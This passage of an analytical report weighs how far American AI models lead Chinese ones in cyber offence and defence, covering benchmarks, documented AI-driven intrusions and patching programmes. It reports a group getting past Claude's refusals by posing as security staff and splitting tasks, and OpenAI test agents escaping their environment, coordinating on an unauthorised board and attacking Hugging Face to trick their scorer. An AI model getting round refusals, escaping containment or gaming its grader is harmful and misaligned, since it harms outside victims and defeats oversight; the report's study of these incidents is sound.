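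A success by an unplanned route is harder to classify. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, Tsarimi (2026) describes how his security company, Enclave, audited a test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over all 11 vulnerable targets. The reviewers read every command and found that the model had used the planned exploit on six targets and an unexpected route on the other five. An attacker wouldn't care which route worked, but if the unexpected routes were easier, the perfect score overstates the model's skill at the exploits the test was meant to measure.

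### Networks without defenders

"The Last Ones" lets models retry steps without penalty, which helps the less reliable model more. With one try at each of the 32 steps, models that are 99% and 95% reliable per step would have attack completion rates 53 percentage points apart. With a second, independent try at each step, they would complete 99.7% and 92% of attempts, a gap of about seven points.

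A defender who reacted to the first failure would prevent that second try, so the American lead could be larger on a guarded network than on this range. It could also be smaller if the American models are easier to detect, which the scores do not measure. Some evaluators do measure stealth. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, included tests of whether the model could avoid detection by security controls.

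### The choice of tests

Developers' own scores are less inflated than readers might expect. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the Japanese institute's 52% and below the 61% in CAISI's more generous best-of-three test. A developer can mislead more by choosing which test to emphasize. On CyberGym, Z.ai put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5, at 84.5% against 83.8%. *GLM-5.3* discloses favourable conditions for that test, including maximum reasoning effort and no time limit. DeepSeek's choice of tests had also made V4 Pro look better.

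The same objection applies to CAISI, because a different list of tests would have given a different lag. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that tests built on flaws with public patches or exploits may reward knowledge of the solution, and ExploitBench, which is on CAISI's list, consists of such flaws. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that offence-only tests, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, leave out what AI adds for defenders. CAISI's cyber score therefore measures a lead in attack skills, not the balance between attackers and defenders.

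CAISI defends its choice of tests by saying that it fixed the V4 Pro list in advance, but such a list can still favour one side, and CAISI changed it before assessing GLM-5.2. Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench measurement because its tasks are private, and CAISI belongs to the government of one of the countries it compares. The best reassurance is that AISI independently reached the same match for GLM-5.2.

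Some results rest on very little data. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than the others. Repeating a test can also change the order of two models. In one run by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% at finding flaws that expose one user's records to another. Semgrep warns in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that such scores vary from run to run, and it promises repeat trials.

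### Which way the errors point

| Source of error | Effect on the measured American lead |
|---|---|
| Software not tuned for open-weight models | Too large |
| Equal token limits, when attackers have equal money | Too large |
| American safeguards off, when the question is public access | Too large |
| Testing open-weight models only one at a time | Probably too large |
| Short tasks inside strong supporting software | Too small |
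| Leaving out the newest American models | Too small |
| American safeguards on, when the question is capability | Too small |
| Free retries on undefended networks | Probably too small |
| Memorized or leaked answers | Too small if the Chinese model benefits more |
| Unreleased models, choice of tests, few attempts | Either direction |

Most of the company tests that found no gap contain errors that hide one. The clearest errors in the official tests exaggerate the gap, especially as a measure of what criminals can obtain. Four months is a reasonable estimate of GLM-5.3's lag in building exploits, but it is probably too short for long attacks, where Irregular's results are consistent with a lag of up to eight months.

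## What does a lead allow an attacker to do?

AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets at once, usually at lower cost. A capability lead helps most against well-defended targets, where success may require an unknown flaw or a long attack that weaker models can't finish. Few of the attacks documented since 2025 clearly needed a frontier model. In some, attackers needed only cheap Chinese open-weight models, known techniques, and leaked or guessed login details. A state with the best model can probably find flaws that its rivals miss, but the public evidence is about faster and broader operations, not stockpiles of such flaws.

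### Four documented attacks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the first use of an exploit and the final selection of data to steal. This account comes from Anthropic alone, and it could see only what the group did through Claude.

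In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems so hard that some may be impossible, and the agents escaped from the test environment. As Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and some had far more tokens than customers can use.

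METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent found login details and a way to make Hugging Face's servers release unrelated files, and hundreds of others were using this method within hours. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI and Hugging Face also published investigations, and outside advisers, including the American security company CrowdStrike, checked OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). The facts are therefore better established than in the other cases, although METR and Redwood examined only one week.

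The other two cases involve ARTEX, a free security-testing program that a Chinese developer published in July 2026. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX uses a separate AI model, which can come from almost any company. The user connects the model and sets a goal, and ARTEX divides the intrusion into tasks for several agents.

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker using ARTEX stole customer data from South Korean banks. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) counts at least five affected lenders. The attacker stole the data of about 25,000 people from one of them, Shinhan Bank, and 40,000 from another, Yegaram Savings Bank, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). CrowdStrike found that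 the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and made some use of GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. It concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The attacker's identity and the full extent of the theft remain unconfirmed, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

On October 17, a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on a larger scale. In 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek but also on a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

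The number of successful break-ins is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations. But according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told another outlet that about 140 had been compromised, including cases in which it has only moderate confidence.

### Did the attackers need a frontier model?

| Case | Main model | Who chose the target | Did it need a frontier model? |
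|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude (closed) | People | Perhaps in 2025, probably not by mid-2026 |
| Hugging Face | Unreleased OpenAI model (closed) | The agents | Unknown |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | A person | Probably not |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek, version not named | People | Probably not |

GTG-1002 used a leading company's model, but its other tools were mostly free programs that security testers already use. AISI later found that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download in June 2026, matched Opus 4.5 on a simulated company network. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 two months after it detected the campaign. By the summer of 2026, a group with the same skills could probably have run a similar operation on an open-weight model, and Anthropic would have had no logs to examine.

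The attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate for an attack that needed a frontier model. An unreleased model led it, but the attack also had hundreds of helpers and an unusually large budget. Only repeating the test with weaker models could separate the effect of the model from the effects of the helpers and the budget.

In the South Korean and Vapor Panda cases, the attackers may have preferred DeepSeek for its price and weak safeguards. According to an FBI advisory quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), attackers running models on their own machines most often chose DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when the user describes an attack as a security test.

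Cost matters because agents process so much text. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI recorded for its range attempts, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,190 with Opus 4.6. If all 200 intrusions used as many tokens, the total would be about $3,300 with DeepSeek or $238,000 with Opus. An intelligence service could afford either model, but a lone criminal might be able to afford only DeepSeek. The actual cost depends on the version of DeepSeek and on how much text the agents reread.

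A stronger model could still have done better. About 30% of Vapor Panda's targets showed no good evidence of a break-in, and a frontier model might have broken into some of them. Investigators also learn only about attacks they detect. A state that used the best model carefully against a few targets would be much less likely to appear in these reports.

### What AI adds at each stage

When choosing a target, an attacker can use AI to survey many at once. GTG-1002, for example, used Claude to catalogue hundreds of services across its targets' systems. But a model doesn't supply a government's intelligence priorities or the secrets its spy service has collected over the years. A better model could not have replaced the earlier access that Vapor Panda relied on when it attacked a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the body's mail server, and the agent used keys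 in the file, which had probably never been changed, to read mailboxes. The operator also supplied a key that supposedly came from a 2024 leak.

The attacker then needs a way in, which may be a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (a zero-day), a flaw whose patch the target hasn't installed, or a working password. A lead in finding flaws matters most for zero-days. Getting in with a password takes much less skill. In one ARTEX campaign, another Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts and had privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

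Attackers were quick to exploit newly disclosed flaws even before frontier AI was used in vulnerability research, according to CrowdStrike. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that in 88% of the cases CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026, the intrusion came within 48 hours of disclosure. Building exploits faster can therefore save attackers at most two days in most of these cases, though AI may let more groups keep up with the fastest.

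The American lead in tests is clearest in building exploits, since the best models took full control of a browser component far more often than their rivals. This ability would help an attacker against a target with up-to-date software and no leaked passwords. In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude could find a flaw, write an exploit and test it in one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. However, Microsoft found that ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques, so the documented ARTEX campaigns provide little evidence of what an advanced exploit-builder would add.

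Inside a network, agents' main advantages are speed and working in parallel. CrowdStrike says that a person typing commands usually manages up to 40 an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. An agent may waste many of those commands on routes that fail, so progress does not increase 38-fold. But Vapor Panda's agents tried several routes at once and switched when one failed. *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that this probably lets one operator use more techniques against more targets than is feasible by hand.

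A model's mistakes make it less useful to an attacker. Claude sometimes falsely reported to GTG-1002 that it had found working passwords, or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its claims. A lead in reliability could be valuable to an attacker because a more reliable model needs less checking.

Finally, the attacker has to use the access. Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting one company's data for GTG-1002, and a person then spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take. Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. The attacker in South Korea still had to find buyers and asked an AI tool where people traded stolen Korean data. Sabotage would require more, including knowledge of the equipment and, for a state, a leader willing to authorise the damage.

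The work that people must still do limits how many operations a team can run. If people must do a fraction *h* of the work, a team can handle up to 1/*h* times as many operations as it could by hand. Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20% human effort implies a five- to tenfold increase, if people's time is the bottleneck. Cutting the human share from 10% to 5% would double the number of operations again. A more reliable model could therefore let its user run many more operations than a rival, even if its exploits were no better.

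### Criminals, intelligence services and armed forces

Criminals can usually pick the easiest victim, so they benefit more from a cheap, available model than from the best one. Their opportunities depend on how capable open-weight models are and how many organisations have weak defences. The South Korean breaches suggest that one person with an open-weight model may be able to rob several banks within days, though police have not ruled out that a group was responsible.

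Intelligence services often have a particular target and want to stay inside it unnoticed. They already employ skilled hackers, so AI mainly lets those people do more. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda was already sophisticated before it adopted ARTEX and that AI let it target hundreds of organisations at once. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models.

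The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, reportedly uses Mythos, a restricted frontier model from Anthropic, for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. Mythos could help break into networks in China or Iran, but the report does not establish what the model has achieved or whether Anthropic's engineers take part in live operations. An agency can also lose access to such a model, as parts of the NSA did with Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

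Armed forces may need an attack to work at a set time, coordinated with ships or aircraft. For them, the difference between a model that completes a network attack once in ten attempts and one that succeeds six or seven times could matter more than price. But even the higher rate is low for an operation that gets only one chance, and AISI measured it on a network without defenders.

US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, is preparing to use AI more widely. Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026) reports that it requested $5 million for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027. In budget documents, the command justifies the money mostly as a way to process data, spot malicious activity and respond to threats faster. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret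 networks* describes a joint task force with the NSA that will assess how to run commercial models safely on highly classified networks.

The US Army's cyber command is building teams of AI agents for defence and attack. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person still oversees all the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Officials previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasises offensive operations and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). These reports are evidence of intent and spending, but they do not show that AI has made American attacks more successful.

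Much less is public about the Cyberspace Force, the branch of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) responsible for cyber operations. An annex to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report covers the Force and the company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). More is public about contractors. Lee describes a group whose employer's clients included the PLA and China's Ministry of State Security. Its engineers built an automated scanning platform years before AI agents could do such work, and the US Justice Department seized the platform's domains in August 2026. China could therefore search for targets on an industrial scale without AI, and AI may help its state hackers less than it would help a newcomer.

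### How long an advantage lasts

A state with the best model could look for zero-days that rival models cannot find, and save them for later. Each saved flaw loses most of its value against well-maintained systems once someone else finds it and the software's maker issues a patch. The length of the lead therefore matters, although it is uncertain how quickly saved flaws would be found and patched.

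Suppose a stock of 100 flaws shrinks by 5% a month while only the leader has a model that can find them, and by 20% a month once rivals and defenders have one too. With a four-month lead, about 81 flaws remain when the others catch up, and 14 remain at the end of the year. With an eight-month lead, 27 remain at the end of the year. The leader can keep adding newly found flaws if its models keep improving, so its stock would also depend on whether it stays ahead.

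Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months of the model's release in April 2026, according to The Decoder. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits four months after that release. A state that planned on a year of exclusive use would have lost much of its advantage in that skill early, although it might still have been ahead in finding flaws or in long attacks.

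A short lead can have effects that outlast it if the state uses it to get inside networks, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already there. GTG-1002, for example, apparently handed access to other teams, which could let an intrusion continue after the original attack ended. A few months with a better model could therefore give a spy service years of access if the victims don't notice.

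No public figures show whether AI has enlarged any state's stockpile of zero-days. CrowdStrike found that exploitation of zero-days rose 42% between 2024 and 2025, but the strongest current models did not exist then, so they cannot have caused the rise. There is much better evidence that AI helps attackers work faster and target more widely. Operations also seem to have become cheaper, though outsiders can only estimate what attackers paid.

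### Attribution and deterrence

Governments try to deter attacks partly by threatening to punish whoever carries them out, which requires knowing who that is. Lee argues that Chinese AI makes attackers harder to identify because Chinese developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report crimes involving their models. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 through its own monitoring, which attackers can avoid by running an open-weight model on their own machines. A smaller gap between closed and open-weight models makes this more attractive because attackers give up less capability to avoid detection.

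Attackers can also divide an operation among several companies' models. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that each company would then see only a piece of the work, which would appear reasonable, and that no single company or agency could reliably reconstruct the whole operation. Shared tools also make attackers harder to identify. Microsoft has observed both criminals and Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX, so finding the program on a network is little evidence of who put it there.

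But AI agents also leave evidence. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts containing Vapor Panda's instructions in Chinese, and the attacker in South Korea left records of AI sessions on servers that investigators could read. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed" because they generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find. It warned that future tools may be quieter. The evidence agents leave is more useful for detecting an attack and linking its parts than for proving who ordered it. Most of the 28 internet addresses that South Korean police connected with the bank attacks seem to have hidden the attacker's real location.

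The country where a model was developed is poor evidence of who used it in an attack. GTG-1002 was a Chinese group using an American model, and the attacker in South Korea used both Chinese and American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese model in cyberattacks that disabled refrigeration at French supermarkets. He offered no evidence about the model, and Chinese state media denied the claim, according to Freedom Bunker. Even if he was right, this wouldn't show that China had helped with the attacks.

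An attack can also happen without anyone ordering it, as in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack peaked. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its government might have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate American operation. The threat of retaliation could not have deterred the attack, because nobody at OpenAI chose to make it, though it might encourage companies to contain their agents better.

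### Can cyber operations decide a conflict?

Sceptics doubt that better hacking changes who wins a war. Taiwan's government networks faced an average of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, and Lee describes the Chinese campaign against the island as industrial-scale espionage. The campaign has given China information but has not forced Taiwan to surrender anything. Anne Keast-Butler, the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, has warned of AI being "weaponised often just below the threshold of traditional warfare" (quoted in FutureScot). None of the four cases above caused reported physical damage.

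Sabotage is also hard to rely on in war. A patch or a changed password may end an attacker's access on the day a commander needs it, and the victim can often repair or replace the damaged systems. Moving faster can make the problem worse if it alerts defenders. A better model may help the attacker regain access sooner, but it can't hold territory, and the attacker can't be certain a disrupted network will stay down long enough to matter.

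The sceptics' argument is weaker when an attacker can hit many organisations at once. Defenders who could restore one power company in a day might struggle to restore 50, especially during an invasion. Vapor Panda shows that a group can run many intrusions at the same time, though it was stealing information, which is easier than causing coordinated damage. Espionage can also influence a war without disabling anything, for example by revealing where an army plans to move.

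## What does a lead allow a defender to do?

A lead gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have models that can find them, as long as only trusted organisations can use the best model. In 2026 the restricted American models found flaws much faster than people could confirm and repair them, so the lead improved security less than one would expect from the number of flaws found. Defenders may well gain in the long run, but only if they repair most of the flaws they find.

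### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its wide availability. AISI cites this window as one reason to measure the gap between closed and open-weight models. For building browser exploits, the window that began with Mythos Preview lasted under five months. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. In June, Anthropic (2026) had predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have comparable models in six to 12 months. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived".

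A lead of a few months may not be long enough to protect every system. In an example with invented figures, an owner takes one month to find a flaw, two to repair it and three to install the patch on all its systems, six months in total. If a rival's model becomes available after four months, the last systems to be patched remain exposed for two more. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

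| Invented case | Months until all systems are safe | Months exposed with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 |
| Finding takes half as long | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Installation takes half as long | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Owner gets the model two months late | 8 | 4 |

The real exposure could be longer. In the original example, the owner publishes the patch at the end of the third month, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If an older model can build an exploit from the patch, the last systems to be patched are exposed for three months, and restricting the best model does not protect them.

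A leading developer can stay ahead even after followers match one of its capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as training gets cheaper, more developers can afford any given level of performance, while the largest investors can use the same savings to reach a higher one. Leaders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first while followers acquire older ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. Each advance would give defenders a new window to repair flaws before followers catch up. But if repairs take six months and a new model exposes more flaws every three or four months, defenders will start each window with repairs left over from the last.

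### Who can use the restricted models

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April by giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Quartz (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan among them. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water, health care and communications sectors. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, which cites the Financial Times.

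Anthropic chose partners whose code many others depend on. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Repairs to widely used products also protect customers who don't use the model, but they don't help an organisation that runs software written only for itself. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers (the people who look after a software project) will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, 200 partners would be just 0.2% of the total.

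Partners may also learn about dangers that outsiders face. Quartz reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in May that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service, launched in August, that uses Mythos 5 to scan code business customers own and gives them a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers cannot instruct the model directly, for example to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. The service could spread the benefit of a restricted model much more widely if nobody finds a way to misuse it.

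OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, admits more organisations. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 3, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that governments can also receive unreleased models through the programme. OpenAI has said it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, but CyberScoop notes that the company reserved its most capable cyber model for specialised work under controlled conditions.

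On September 3 OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Priority goes to water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and other American organisations with small security budgets. OpenAI intended to extend the offer to partner countries in the following weeks. The commitment came days after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, so many of these defenders probably missed the head start that Mythos Preview had made possible. Some had help earlier, when OpenAI offered water utilities up to $1 million in credits after attacks on American water systems.

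Allied governments therefore have some access, but they depend on American companies to grant it and on Washington not to restrict it.

### What became of the discoveries

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. No public count shows how many the partners have confirmed, patched or installed fixes for. Cloudflare, a partner that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, another partner, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This increase is the best evidence that a more capable model made a difference, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

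There is a fuller record for open-source software, where Anthropic ran its own search of more than 1,000 projects. These were the figures on May 22 for flaws rated high or critical:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
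| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

About 91% of the findings that people checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had passed on 175 of the 530 without a human check, at the maintainers' request. The patch count was low partly because it was taken early and partly because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

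The later figures are not much better. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes in Anthropic's records as of November 2. These findings are candidates, which Anthropic's dashboard (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result a "staggering failure", but 217 out of 37,966, or 0.6%, is not the share of real flaws that maintainers have repaired.

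A better comparison uses the reports that maintainers received. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public ledger in September and 2,096 that had been reported but not confirmed as fixed, a repair rate of 9%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, which would raise the rate to about 18% if the number of reports were the same. Over the next eight weeks, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 candidates and 15 fixes.

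The severity of the flaws is also disputed. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Perhaps most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or perhaps the software's owners fixed them in time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's result is some evidence against his view, but Mozilla is a partner in the programme.

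### Where the delay lies

A defender's first delay is confirming that the vulnerabilities a model finds are real. By October 8, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that rate of 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if Claude found nothing more. An attacker with a comparable model doesn't need to confirm every finding and can stop at the first one that works.

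Anthropic responded with a free scanner that sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers assessed 97 serious findings in an early trial: 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. Results were worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. By VulnCheck's count, its maintainers judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Skipping the human check shifts the work of checking reports from Anthropic to the maintainers, who may have even less time.

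Repair is slow mainly because maintainers have too many reports. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer with only one to fix could easily finish within a four-month window. Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. For these repairs, having the authority to change the code mattered more than having the most capable model.

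OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shows how far finding flaws can outpace fixing them. In October, an unreleased model built 948 working exploits, each able to turn limited access to a machine into full control. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. During the ten-day search, other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of the same general kind. OpenAI said it was reporting its discoveries and submitting patches, starting with the most critical.

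A finished patch still has to reach the machines that need it. In mid-October, Linux kernel developers changed four lines of code to fix a flaw that could let an outsider take over certain servers without logging in. On October 31, two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still listed as vulnerable, and Hackaday reports that someone already appeared to be scanning the internet for affected servers. Users of those versions had to wait for their suppliers to release an update before they could install it.

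Old software slows this stage because a patch for the current version may not fit an earlier one. IBM and Red Hat say they have fixed more than 400 flaws in widely used Java libraries and rewritten the fixes for the versions their customers run. Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson calls that rewriting the real work. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that non-customers must wait for the public release, and the companies did not name the libraries or say how severe the flaws were.

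Normal disclosure rules take up much of a short lead. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The delay gives users time to update before the details are public, but 90 days is three-quarters of a four-month lead.

### Does the advantage pass to defenders?

Optimists argue that defenders can find flaws before attackers do and fix each one once for everyone. A software company can test its code before release, when no attacker has seen it, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to do this. Anthropic hopes this will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage.

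*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives this argument some theoretical support. In its simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can use an average of 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws. If the defender repairs only a share r of the flaws it finds, the average is 100 × p × (1 − rp).

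| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better AI models help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws and help the defender after that, but in the last column they never help the defender. The turning point in this mathematical model is at p = 1/(2r), so it exists only if the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds. The repair rates for Anthropic's open-source reports, 9 to 18%, are far below half, though they should rise as maintainers work through the backlog.

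The calculation assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. This is too pessimistic if similar models tend to find the same flaws, because the defender will then have already repaired more of the flaws that the attacker finds. Some discoveries overlap in practice, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Even in the best case, the defender still has a problem because the attacker needs only one success. If both sides find 99% of the flaws and the defender repairs every flaw it finds, an average of one usable flaw remains, and there is about a 63% chance of at least one. A single flaw often gives an attacker only part of what they need, but finding and repairing flaws one at a time is unlikely to make a large program safe.

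Defenders can also remove many flaws at once by rewriting old software in a memory-safe language, which blocks most of the errors that let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. Such rewrites used to be too expensive for most owners, and Anthropic lists them among the tasks that models like Mythos Preview can do. PortBench tests a very similar task, and Chinese models trail far behind on it, so a lead in software engineering may be as useful to a defender as a lead in finding flaws. But the best models still failed about a fifth of PortBench's checks, and a bank could not accept a rewritten payment system with that many errors.

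Another method is to reduce the amount of code that strangers can reach. Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. After Anthropic reported its findings to OpenSSH, a common tool for remote access, its developers released a version that put about 20% of the code out of reach of users who had not logged in. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* quotes Anthropic's argument that this reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in that code, including any that attackers are already using.

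None of this helps equipment that nobody maintains. A factory controller whose manufacturer has closed will not receive a patch or a rewrite, however good the defender's model is. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said, "We all have systems we can't patch." Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports his advice to design networks that don't depend on patching everything.

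Each patch also gives attackers information, and AI reduces the time and money needed to use it. Kumari describes a test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit. The work took 20 minutes of a person's attention and about $20 in model fees. A defender who finds and publishes more flaws could therefore leave organizations that update slowly worse off for a time. Large technology companies that update automatically may benefit first, and hospitals and water plants with old equipment much later, if ever.

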